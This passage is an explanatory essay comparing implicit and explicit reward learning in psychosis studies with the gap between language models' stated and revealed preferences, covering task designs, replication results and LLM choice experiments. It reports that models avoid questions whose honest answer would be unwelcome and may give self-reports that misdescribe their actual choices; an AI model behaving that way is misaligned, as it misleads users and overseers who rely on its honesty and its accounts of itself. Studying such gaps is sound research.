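# Implicit and explicit reward learning as a guide to language models' stated and revealed preferences

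## The two distinctions being compared

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program tries something, a good or bad result follows, and the learner becomes more or less likely to do it again. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reward learning in humans. *Implicit reward learning* is a gradual shift in choices towards whatever has brought reward, and psychologists think it can happen without awareness of the pattern. *Explicit reward learning* is learning which option brings reward by forming a representation of its value that the learner can hold in mind and use. Studies of psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that marks schizophrenia and some related disorders, report that patients learn normally on implicit tasks and poorly on explicit ones.

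Economists distinguish between the preferences people state when asked and the preferences their choices reveal. AI researchers have applied this distinction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, since a model may state one preference and choose differently. The distinction resembles the one between implicit and explicit reward learning, because each contrasts what someone does with something closer to what they could put into words. It is much less clear that the finding in patients gives any reason to expect a language model's stated preferences to differ from those its choices reveal.

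### Prediction errors

Most theories of reward learning start from the *prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a gambler expects a slot machine to pay half a coin per pull on average, so the estimate is 0.5. The next pull pays 1. The error is 0.5, but one payout may be luck, so the gambler raises the estimate by only a fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 0.55. If the pull after that pays nothing, the error is −0.55 and the estimate falls to 0.495. In symbols, with $V$ for the estimate, $r$ for the reward and $\alpha$ for the fraction:

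$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The fraction sets the speed of learning. At $\alpha = 0.1$, ten payouts in a row raise the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.83. At $\alpha = 1$, a single payout raises it to 1, and a single missed payout drops it to 0. With a small fraction, the estimate therefore averages over a long history, while with a large one it depends mostly on the latest outcomes.

*Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller version of the rule, which adds to the reward received the value of the next situation, reduced slightly because it lies in the future. This lets a learner come to value a bell that reliably precedes food, as well as the food itself. In recordings from monkeys and rodents, the midbrain neurons that release dopamine behave similarly. They fire strongly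 at a surprising reward and fall quiet when an expected one does not arrive. With experience, their response moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it.

Nothing in the arithmetic requires the learner to know that any learning is going on.

### Implicit and explicit reward learning

A shopper who gradually comes to favour the quicker checkout without noticing that it is quicker has learned implicitly. A shopper who has worked out that the checkout by the door is quicker on weekdays has learned explicitly, and can deliberately use it on Tuesday, avoid it on Saturday, and drop the habit when the cashier changes. Both would join the same queue on an ordinary Tuesday, so watching them then would not show how each had learned.

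In *Explicit and Implicit Reinforcement Learning Across the Psychosis Spectrum*, Barch, Carter and colleagues (2017) assign the two kinds of learning to different parts of the brain. They link implicit learning to dopamine signals running from the midbrain to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, deep below the cortex. Explicit learning also draws on upper frontal and parietal regions of the cortex, which support *working memory* (the ability to hold and use a small amount of information for a short time), and on the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, which helps represent what things are worth.

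Luther, Raugh and Strauss (2025), in *Probabalistic reinforcement learning impairments predict negative symptom severity and risk for conversion*, describe much the same division in terms of speed. In their account, a prefrontal system can revise an option's value from one trial to the next, while a basal-ganglia system learns gradually over many trials. Both systems use prediction errors, so an error signal alone does not distinguish them.

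The anatomical division between implicit and explicit learning is less clear than this suggests. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) report that dopamine in the striatum affects both sides of this division. The tasks don't fully separate the two kinds of learning either, because participants in an "implicit" task can notice the pattern. The term "explicit" is also easy to misread, because the main psychiatric studies scored explicit learning by what participants chose, not by what they said about their choices.

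### Stated and revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). On the simplest rule, a person holds X to be at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. Someone who takes an apple from a bowl of apples and pears reveals that they hold apples to be at least as good as pears. If they never take a pear while there are apples in the bowl, they strictly prefer apples.

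A *stated preference* is a preference someone gives in answer to a question, when the answer has no consequences. Environmental economists use surveys to collect stated preferences about goods that have no market, such as a cleaner lake, because they can't observe people buying them. A survey might ask whether the respondent would pay a certain sum for a certain improvement in the water. A Cambridge textbook chapter, *Stated Preference Methods* (2023), describes the approach as collecting what respondents say they would do in carefully constructed hypothetical situations.

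Stated and revealed preferences can differ. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) reports that in some settings, though not all, people say they would pay more than they pay in experiments. These are ordinary survey respondents with no suspected deficit in learning from reward. So a stated–revealed gap does not require impaired explicit learning, even in humans, and such a gap in a language model has at least one human precedent unrelated to psychosis.

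According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), early research studied models' stated preferences through survey-style questions, and later research moved towards observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. The later work often uses "revealed preference" loosely. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for instance, a model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the decisions it makes when the prompt describes a concrete situation.

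In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to this usage. Their example is an experiment in which a model was told it controlled a runaway trolley and asked whether it would change the track. The model controlled no trolley, and probably did not believe it did, so its reply was another answer to a hypothetical question. In their own experiments, the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. Economists use the same method with people, usually with money at stake, to give them a reason to choose honestly. For the model, the stake is the work itself. This is the strict sense of *revealed preference*, a preference inferred from choices whose consequences the chooser then faces. It is the sense worth keeping, because under the loose one a "gap" may only be a difference between two styles of question.

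Philosophers disagree about whether language models have preferences. Those who take preferences to be states of mind tend to say that machines lack them, though they allow that a machine's behaviour can have the structure of choice. Others count as a preference whatever plays the right part in producing and explaining behaviour, and on that view a machine could have preferences. Wang and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

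The dispute does affect how to read a model's answers, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of people's statements of their preferences, either as further behaviour, on a par with any other choice, or as reports from people with privileged access to their own minds. If a model's answers are only further behaviour, a gap between its stated and revealed preferences means that it behaves differently in two settings, but if they are reports, the gap means that the reports are wrong.

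### How reward reaches a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a prompt into probabilities for what comes next. Reward can act on the model in two ways.

One is training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the loop in plain terms. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the loop starts again with another prompt. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

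$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x,y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities, $\pi_\theta$, move away from those of the model that training started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It keeps the model from wandering into gibberish that happens to score well.

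Reward of this kind can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces some of the time. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a film quotation, with no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time before training, learned to do it after a slow start. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Giving partial credit for close attempts can solve this problem. In either case, the model's probabilities have changed by the end of training, but the scores themselves are not kept.

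The other way is through the prompt. A program can show a model its earlier attempts at a task, each with its score, and ask for another attempt. This is a case of *in-context learning*, a model's use of examples or feedback in its prompt with no change to its weights. If someone clears the prompt, whatever the model learned from it is lost.

Researchers disagree about how much the scores affect the responses. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) argues that this amounts to reinforcement learning, since responses improve as scored attempts accumulate. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., 2026) tests six small and mid-range models, three with open weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct) and three with closed weights (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). It concludes that the scores have a small effect and that the models mostly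 imitate the earlier attempts.

Training on reward could be matched to implicit learning, because it is slow and changes the weights, and feedback in the prompt to explicit learning, because it is quick and temporary. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) comes closest to a published argument for this mapping. It compares in-context learning to human working memory and learning in the weights to slow trial and error, and shows that a single network can do both. In these networks, as in people, when the fast kind of learning succeeds, it leaves fewer errors for the slow kind to learn from. However, the networks learned categories and locations rather than which option gives more reward, and the study did not ask them to state preferences.

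A model's answer to "which task would you rather do?" comes from the same weights as its choice of task, and a developer can reward particular answers during training, just as it can reward particular choices. Training, the slow route, can therefore shape both stated and revealed preferences. Neither the psychology nor the engineering is enough to justify matching implicit learning with revealed preferences and explicit learning with stated ones.

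### Three things "predicts" could mean

The claim that the psychiatric finding predicts a gap in language models could mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The boldest claim is that the same cause is at work in patients and in models. Since a language model has no striatum and no dopamine, that cause would have to be more abstract than anatomy. Perhaps both have a slow store of past reward that drives choices and a fast, limited store that supports statements, and the fast one is failing. To test this, researchers would have to find the two stores in a model, weaken the fast one, and show that the gap between stated and revealed preferences widens while the choices stay the same. If they succeeded, they could use the psychiatric finding to predict how untested models behave. They could expect, for instance, a smaller gap in a model that makes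 better use of its prompt.

Patients and models might instead show the same pattern for unrelated reasons, since different processes can produce the same behaviour. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets on human reward learning, covering 594 people. Researchers usually explain such data by working memory plus slow learning from prediction errors, but working memory plus a habit-like process fitted better. The habit process strengthens whatever action a person has just taken, right or wrong, so on its own it performs at chance. When working memory steers early choices towards the good option, however, the habit process repeats those choices, and the combination looks just like slow learning from reward. Because these two accounts are so hard to tell apart even in humans, similar behaviour in a patient and a language model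 is very weak evidence about the processes inside either.

On this second reading, the evidence has to come from measuring stated and revealed preferences in many models and seeing how often the two differ. The patients would have contributed little more than a suggestion of where to look.

The likeness could also come from the tests. Two tests that differ in difficulty, scoring or noise can give different results even when there is no underlying difference. Barch and colleagues write that their implicit and explicit tasks were too different to compare directly. The implicit task measured a shift towards the answer that was rewarded more often, while the explicit task mostly measured accuracy. A noisy measure of that shift could miss a deficit that a good measure of accuracy would detect.

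Measuring preferences in language models brings added problems, such as position bias, where a model favours an option because of its place in the list. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, and found a large position bias in several. They shuffled the order of the options and corrected for the bias. Without such precautions, a model that always took the first option would state a preference for poetry over sorting in a survey that listed poetry first, then choose sorting in a task that listed sorting first. The results would show a complete gap between stated and revealed preferences, even though the model had no preference between the two activities.

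To test this reading, researchers would give the same test twice, swap the order of the options, allow "neither" as an answer, and see how much of the gap remains. They would have to do this separately for patients and models, because flaws in a face-recognition task and in a multiple-choice prompt need different fixes.

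## What the studies of psychosis found

The claim that patients learn normally on implicit tasks and poorly on explicit ones depends mainly on results from two computer tasks. A consortium of American research centres adapted both tasks from earlier experiments, hoping to use them in drug trials, and published results from two separate samples, in 2017 and 2021. The patients had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder (psychosis combined with episodes of depression or mania) or bipolar disorder with a history of psychosis.

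### The implicit task

The implicit task looks like a test of eyesight. A cross appears on a screen for half a second, followed by a simple drawing of a face without a mouth. The mouth then appears for a tenth of a second before a row of symbols covers it, and the participant presses one of two keys to say whether it was long or short. Other versions ask about the nose or the eyes. The difference is small (11.5 against 13 millimetres in one version), so people often have to guess.

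A session has three blocks of 60 trials. About 40% of correct answers win five cents, and all other answers get no feedback. For some participants, the program rewards correct "long" answers three times as often as correct "short" ones, and for others it does the reverse. Participants are not told about this difference. Researchers call the stimulus rewarded more often *rich* and the other one *lean*. If a participant answers wrongly when a payment was due, the program pays the next correct answer of the same type, which keeps the ratio close to three to one.

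Someone who wins more often by answering "long" may start to answer "long" when unsure. This tendency is the *response bias*. Lewandowski, Whitton and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Learning, Neurocognition, Social Cognition, and Symptomatology in Psychosis*, calculate it as follows:

$$\log b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\log\left(\frac{\text{Rich}_{\text{correct}} \times \text{Lean}_{\text{incorrect}}}{\text{Rich}_{\text{incorrect}} \times \text{Lean}_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

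Each term is a number of trials. A wrong answer to the lean stimulus is a "rich" answer, so both terms in the numerator are counts of "rich" answers and both terms in the denominator are counts of "lean" answers.

Suppose a participant sees each mouth 30 times. They get the rich one right 27 times and wrong 3 times, and the lean one right 20 times and wrong 10 times. The fraction is (27 × 10) / (3 × 20), or 4.5. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.65, and half of that gives a bias of about 0.33. Another participant, who gets each mouth right 24 times and wrong 6 times, has a bias of zero. The two participants have almost the same accuracy, with 47 and 48 correct out of 60, but only the first has shifted towards the rich answer.

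The formula is undefined if any count is zero, so researchers often add 0.5 to all four, which lowers the first participant's bias to 0.30. They also separately score *discriminability*, how well a person can tell the two mouths apart. A patient who has trouble telling them apart can therefore still have a normal response bias.

In another version of the task, participants start with $3.60 and lose five cents for some of their wrong answers. One of the two answers costs them money three times as often as the other, and learning is measured as a bias away from that answer.

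### The explicit task

In the explicit task, participants know that there is something to learn. They see two pictures of landscapes or other natural scenes and have to find out which is the better choice. They learn four such pairs at the same time.

In two of the pairs, choosing the better picture usually wins a nickel and choosing the worse one usually wins nothing. In the other two, choosing the better picture usually lets participants keep their money and choosing the worse one usually costs them a nickel. These outcomes occur 90% of the time in one pair of each kind and 80% of the time in the other. A message such as "Win!" or "Keep your money!" follows every choice. Training lasts 160 trials, 40 for each pair, and the score is the percentage on which the participant picks the better picture.

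Participants then complete a *transfer phase* of 72 trials, in which they pick the "best" picture from each pair. The pictures appear in new pairs, mixed with some of the old pairs. Participants no longer get feedback, so they have to rely on what they have already learned.

The most informative new pair combines a picture that usually won money with one that usually avoided a loss. When the pictures did so 90% of the time, choosing the first earned 4.5 cents on average, while choosing the second lost half a cent. Anyone who remembers what the pictures were worth should prefer the first.

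A learner that relied only on prediction errors might have no preference between a picture that wins money and one that avoids a loss. Suppose it keeps one running expectation for each pair of pictures and strengthens whichever choice beats that expectation. While it is still choosing at random, it expects to gain 2.5 cents from the winning pair and to lose 2.5 cents on the losing pair. Winning five cents and losing nothing are then both 2.5 cents better than expected, so the learner strengthens both choices equally. Luther and colleagues use this pairing to tell whether a participant has trouble with prediction errors or with representing what a reward is worth.

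### Two large samples

Barch and colleagues analysed data from 203 people who had passed the practice rounds: 55 healthy controls, 57 people with schizophrenia, 48 with schizoaffective disorder and 43 with bipolar disorder. All the patients were in a stable phase of treatment, with no recent change in medication.

For the implicit task, the researchers left out everyone who had judged the distance between the eyes, because that judgment turned out to be too difficult. This left 168 people in the version with gains and 170 in the version with losses. All four groups developed the expected bias in both versions, with no significant difference between them.

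In the version with gains, the bias did not grow significantly from the first block to the third, which fits poorly with gradual learning. The rewards probably did cause the bias, because the researchers varied which key and which face brought more reward, so an initial liking for one of them should have averaged out. But most of the bias must have developed within the first 60 trials. In the version with losses, the bias did grow from block to block.

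On the explicit task, people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder picked the better picture less often than controls did, for both gains and losses. Poorer working memory accounted for part of the difference. The bipolar group did not differ significantly from the controls.

The transfer phase suggests that these patients had learned something, but less precisely than controls. Every group could tell a picture that had usually led to a win from one that had usually led to a loss. But when both pictures came from winning pairs, people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder were less likely than controls to choose the one that had led to wins more often. They did not differ significantly from controls on the most informative pairing, which set a picture that had usually led to a win against one that had usually avoided a loss.

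Psychologists call a result like this, in which a group is impaired on one task but not on another, a *dissociation*. It may mean that the tasks measure two separate kinds of learning. People's scores on one task did not correlate with their scores on the other, which fits that explanation, but two noisy tests of the same ability could also fail to correlate.

Clinicians had also rated each patient's loss of motivation and pleasure, which are *negative symptoms* of psychosis. Patients with more severe ratings did worse on the explicit task, whatever their diagnosis. The relationship was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in accuracy among patients. On the implicit task, these patients tended to have a slightly larger bias, which the researchers had not expected.

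The consortium then tested a new, larger sample of 75 controls, 68 people with schizophrenia, 60 with schizoaffective disorder and 62 with bipolar disorder. Pratt, Barch and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Replicability of Implicit and Explicit Reinforcement Learning Paradigms*, report that the main pattern held but several details did not. The table compares the results, using the first of the new sample's two testing sessions.

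| | Barch and colleagues | Pratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit task, gains | No significant group difference | No significant group difference |
| Implicit task, losses | No significant group difference | Larger bias in schizoaffective disorder |
| Explicit task, schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder | Worse than controls | Worse than controls |
| Explicit task, bipolar disorder | Not significantly different from controls | Worse than controls |
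| Easier part of the explicit task | Avoiding losses | Winning money |
| More severe motivation symptoms | Worse explicit learning | No robust link |

The larger bias in schizoaffective disorder had disappeared by the second session, a month later, so it may have been a chance result. In any case, it was not a deficit. In the second session, the bias in the gains version of the implicit task grew from block to block, as expected with gradual learning.

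The bipolar result is harder to dismiss. All three patient groups were less accurate than controls on the explicit task and did not differ significantly from one another. Pratt and colleagues describe this as a replication, although the bipolar group in the 2017 study had not differed significantly from controls. If the newer result is right, poor explicit learning is common to several disorders that involve psychosis, rather than limited to schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder as the 2017 result would suggest.

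The two samples also differed in which kind of feedback was easier to learn from. In the newer sample, the gap between patients and controls was greater for avoiding losses than for gaining rewards. Together, the samples fit better with a general difficulty in learning which choice is best than with a particular difficulty in learning from rewards, which some earlier researchers thought patients had.

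The link with symptoms did not replicate either. Loss of motivation was not related to explicit learning, even though the patients' symptoms were about as severe as in the first sample. Pratt and colleagues also searched for combinations of symptoms that correlated with combinations of task scores. They found one, involving hallucinations and delusions, mania and the avoidance of losses, but it disappeared when they tested it on patients left out of the calculation.

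Two findings held in both samples. People with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder performed normally on the implicit task with gains, and their explicit learning was poor. Both samples came from the same consortium and used the same tasks, so they cannot show whether other tests would give the same pattern.

### Earlier and contrary findings

Earlier work had already found the 2017 result for the implicit task. *Reward Processing in Schizophrenia* (Gold, Waltz and colleagues, 2008) reviews eight experiments from the same group, including one by Erin Heerey and colleagues on the same kind of face task. The patients had more trouble than controls telling the mouths apart, but they developed the same bias towards the answer that was rewarded more often. When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, none of the patients had noticed the difference in reward.

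This is the best evidence here that the face task can measure learning without awareness. But it relies on what participants reported afterwards, and people may forget a suspicion or not think it worth mentioning. A stricter test would have participants hold something in memory while they judge the faces. If the bias depended on conscious reasoning, the extra load should weaken it. Barch and colleagues predicted that the load would not weaken the bias, but knew of no one who had tried this.

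Gold and colleagues also point out that the patients may have reached the normal bias in an unusual way. A participant who treats the absence of a payment as bad news would gradually learn to avoid the lean answer. On the face task, this would produce the same bias as learning to seek the rich answer, so the task can't be used to distinguish the two.

Lewandowski and colleagues found no group difference in response bias either. It averaged 0.16 for controls, 0.13 for people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, and 0.10 for people with bipolar disorder. Both patient groups were worse than controls at telling the mouths apart.

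With only 29 controls and 79 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The averages and their spread suggest that the schizophrenia group's true bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 above the controls' to 0.13 below it, and a drop of 0.13 would remove most of the bias. The researchers also excluded ten patients, but no controls, for poor-quality data, which may have made the patients look better than they were.

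The task can detect a deficit in some groups, since Gold and colleagues cite a finding that depressed people fail to develop the bias towards rewarded answers. Two earlier studies of bipolar disorder, neither focused on patients with psychosis, also found signs of impaired implicit learning. Mood might explain some of the disagreement. In Barch and colleagues' bipolar group, patients with more symptoms of mania tended to have a larger bias (a correlation of 0.65). A bipolar sample's average could therefore depend on how many of its members were manic when tested.

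Results from other supposedly implicit tasks are mixed. In the weather prediction task, participants guess rain or sunshine from cards that predict each with a certain probability, and learn from feedback. Barch and colleagues cite four studies in which people with schizophrenia improved at about the normal rate, although in some of these they reached a lower final level. Two others found slower learning.

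This task may not be a good test of implicit learning. People learn less on it when they have to do a memory task at the same time, which suggests that they partly work out the answers deliberately. Some of the patients' difficulty could therefore come from explicit learning. This explanation doesn't apply as easily to every contrary result. Gold and colleagues also list deficits in learning movements and sequences of positions, and conclude that no principled explanation yet accounts for the whole pattern.

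The clearest apparent contradiction comes from Le, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Aberrant reward processing to positive versus negative outcomes across psychotic disorders*. They found that 101 patients with various psychotic disorders did worse than 48 controls on what they call an implicit task. On each trial, participants chose between two slot machines that looked different. A good machine gave a pleasant result 80% of the time, a bad one gave an unpleasant result 80% of the time, and a neutral one gave each kind of result equally often. The results were pictures of happy, angry or neutral faces in one half of the task, and pictures of money in the other.

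The patients did clearly worse than controls when choosing between a good machine and a neutral one, but did not differ significantly when they had to avoid a bad machine.

Le and colleagues call the task implicit because they did not tell participants the odds, or even that one machine was better. But its design is much closer to the explicit task described above. Participants choose between two visible options, see the result each time, and score by picking the better one. They could easily form a conscious opinion about a machine after a few tries. On that reading, the study is another example of poor explicit learning and there is no contradiction.

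This argument becomes circular if researchers call a task explicit whenever patients do badly on it, because they could then never find impaired implicit learning. They need to classify tasks using evidence about how healthy people do them, such as whether they notice the pattern or need working memory. By that standard, the slot machines remain unclassified, and the face task's classification has only modest support.

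Studies of explicit learning agree more on whether there is a deficit than on what causes it. In 2012, Gold's group gave the picture task to 47 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. According to Luther and colleagues, patients had trouble learning to win money but could learn to avoid losses. Those with more severe negative symptoms were also less likely to prefer a picture that often won money to one that often avoided a loss. The learner described above, which has working prediction errors but no record of what each picture is worth, would behave this way.

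This explanation would account for why some patients do not pursue things they enjoy, but the result on that pairing did not replicate in the larger 2017 sample, where patients had trouble with losses as well as gains. Gold and colleagues' earlier experiments had also shown only weak links with negative symptoms. The correlations occasionally reached 0.3 or 0.4 but were usually lower, and they were no stronger than those for ordinary cognitive tests unrelated to reward.

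### Work published in 2025

Luther and colleagues gave the picture task to 46 young people at high risk of psychosis and 51 controls. The high-risk group had milder or earlier signs of illness but had not developed a psychotic disorder, so if they learned poorly, it could not simply be a result of years of illness.

They did worse than controls on only one of the four pairs, the one where the better picture won money 80% of the time. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, and they improved as much as controls from the first block to the last. In the transfer phase, they were less likely to prefer a frequent winner to a frequent loser, which is the easiest of the new choices. They did not differ from controls when choosing between a frequent winner and a frequent loss avoider.

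Within the high-risk group, however, participants who were less interested in other people had a weaker preference for the frequent winner in that last pairing. A weaker preference was also associated with a higher estimated risk of developing psychosis. The researchers calculated this risk with a formula based on current symptoms and did not follow participants to see who became ill. The formula counts negative symptoms, so the association with risk may partly reflect those symptoms.

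Luther and colleagues cite a separate study in which people at high risk of psychosis learned normally on an implicit task. The dissociation may therefore begin before the illness, but in a much weaker form. Nobody has shown both normal implicit learning and impaired explicit learning in the same high-risk group.

Other recent work used *reversal learning*, a different explicit task in which one option is rewarded more often until the program, without warning, starts rewarding another more often. Gold and colleagues described an experiment in which 37 patients learned the first rule about as well as 25 controls but adapted to fewer switches. This suggested that patients had difficulty giving up a choice that was no longer rewarded.

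In a larger study, *Computational Modeling of Reversal Learning Impairments in Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder*, MacDonald, Patzelt and colleagues (2025) modelled the trial-by-trial choices of 225 people, 177 of them patients. No patient group had trouble reversing its preference after the rewards switched. Instead, the patients made more errors throughout the task, apparently because they too often abandoned a choice that had just brought a reward.

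All three patient groups, including the one with bipolar disorder, tended to switch to another option immediately after a win, which supports the newer of the consortium's two results on bipolar patients. The tendency was also related to general cognitive ability. Patients who switch this way may well have registered the win, but they seem not to use it in their next decision, which fits the idea of a problem with fast, deliberate learning.

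### Medication

Nearly all of these results come from patients taking medication. Most antipsychotic drugs block D2 dopamine receptors. Deserno, Boehme and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*, explain that the drugs act on the same receptors in the striatum that respond to dopamine released by prediction errors. The drugs could therefore cause a learning deficit in patients who would otherwise learn normally, or hide a deficit that the illness causes.

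Barch and colleagues argue that medication probably did not cause the poor explicit learning, because their bipolar patients were as likely as the others to take antipsychotics but did not have the deficit. The bipolar patients were on lower doses, which weakens the argument, but across all the patients, those on higher doses did not do significantly worse on either task.

Pratt and colleagues' sample offers better evidence that antipsychotics are unlikely to be the whole explanation for poor explicit learning, though they may make it worse. About half of the bipolar patients took one of the newer antipsychotics, compared with 95% of those with schizoaffective disorder and 88% of those with schizophrenia, yet the bipolar group did no better than the others on the explicit task. Deserno and colleagues also list a study in which 24 unmedicated people with schizophrenia were impaired at reversal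 learning.

An effect of medication is harder to rule out on the implicit task, where the drugs may have made patients look normal. There is a precedent in brain imaging. Deserno and colleagues report that across three studies covering 68 unmedicated patients, the lower part of the striatum responded less than usual when patients expected a reward. Patients on newer antipsychotics mostly showed a normal response.

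Animal research suggests how a drug could have this effect on the face task. *ENX-104*, a 2025 study, used a rodent version of the task to test a drug that blocks D2 receptors and the closely related D3 receptors. The researchers expected a low dose to increase response bias and a high dose to reduce it. Dopamine-releasing cells have receptors of this type that limit how much dopamine they release, so a low dose that blocks mainly these should increase dopamine release. A high dose should also block the receptors on the cells that receive the signal. If antipsychotics work similarly in people, a patient's normal response bias could result from an illness that lowers it and a drug that raises it. No study described here has tested this in patients.

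Testing unmedicated patients would help, but Gold and colleagues warn that these patients are often in their first episode of psychosis, when they are under severe stress and their dopamine levels may be temporarily abnormal. Medicated patients are more stable, but the effects of their illness are mixed with those of their drugs. Gold and colleagues recommend combining results from both groups, perhaps with studies of healthy relatives.

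The consortium could have made part of this comparison. Pratt and colleagues recruited 48 unmedicated people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, but left them out of the published analysis. For now, the finding of normal implicit learning applies to people with psychosis who are stable and taking medication.

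## The case that the pattern carries over to language models

Language models don't have schizophrenia or take antipsychotics, so if their choices don't match what they say about themselves, the cause must lie in how developers build them. That process could plausibly produce such a mismatch.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of medical cases and scores it much lower for missing an illness than for raising a false alarm. The model comes to diagnose illness more readily, but it never has to describe this change and has no record of the scores. If a user then asks how it weighs the two errors, its answer has to come from another source, perhaps the training text, which probably contains many descriptions of how careful doctors and AI assistants behave. That answer could sound sensible and still describe the model's actual diagnoses poorly.

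On this view, a model's choices correspond to the patients' implicit learning, because reward has shaped them gradually and without needing words. Its *self-reports* (what it says about its own preferences, values or likely behaviour) correspond to explicit learning. If the comparison holds, models' choices should be orderly, but their self-reports should be a poor guide to them.

The argument combines findings from separate studies, and none of the researchers argues from psychiatry. Its weakest premise is about where self-reports come from, because training can shape a model's answers as well as its choices. The comparison also treats the patients' explicit task as if it measured self-reports.

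### Orderly choices

A self-report can misdescribe a pattern in a model's choices only if the pattern exists. The best evidence for such a pattern comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues, because their 20 models had to start work on whatever they picked. Every trial was a *forced choice*, meaning the model had to pick one of the options rather than answer "neither" or "it depends".

In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a version twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. Each model made 900 choices. A model might take the short version because it favours brief replies, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that called for about the same amount of text. Models usually took the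 short version more often when the work was tedious.

This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before they answer and 0.58 among the nine that answer directly. The second correlation could be due to chance because the group is so small.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The models favoured explaining concepts over recommending products or making ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. The third experiment used samples of professional work, and models tended to prefer scientific and technical jobs to those in real estate.

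The researchers measured how consistent the choices were by looking for circles, in which a model picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. On the questions, more capable models produced fewer circles (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this trend came from models with a strong position bias, which can also produce circles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. On the professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25 and not statistically significant.

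Capable models' choices therefore seem orderly, at least on the questions tested. But the main experiments did not compare those choices with the models' stated preferences, so they can't show a gap between the two.

They also weaken the first step of the argument, that reward shapes choices. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, but the models avoid it. On the face task, by contrast, patients shifted towards whichever answer was rewarded more often.

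A defender could reply that training probably rewards a model for doing its assigned task and seldom lets it choose between tasks. Reward could then improve its temperature conversions without making it more likely to choose them. A defender who argues this can still claim that the model's choices are orderly, but not that the order comes from reward, which was the main reason for comparing the choices to implicit reward learning. Wang and colleagues could not test where the preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

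### Stated costs and fitted costs

The most detailed evidence directly comparing choices with self-reports comes from medical decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on diagnoses of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Developers have since released stronger models.

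The researchers first gave the model a short description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could decide on a diagnosis, and which one it would give if it had to. If the model replied that it could not decide, they counted this as deferring.

They then worked backwards from the decisions to the costs that would best explain them. Let $p$ be the probability of illness that the model stated. Each option has an expected cost:

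$$L_{\text{ill}} = (1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}} \qquad L_{\text{well}} = p\,c_{\text{miss}} \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_{\text{defer}}$$

The method assumes that a model usually takes the cheapest option but sometimes doesn't, with the probability of each option $a$ given by

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L_a}}{e^{-L_{\text{ill}}} + e^{-L_{\text{well}}} + e^{-L_{\text{defer}}}}$$

The fitted penalties are those that make the observed decisions most probable. Only their ratios matter, such as how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

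Finally, the researchers asked the model to state the costs itself and compared its answer with the fitted ones.

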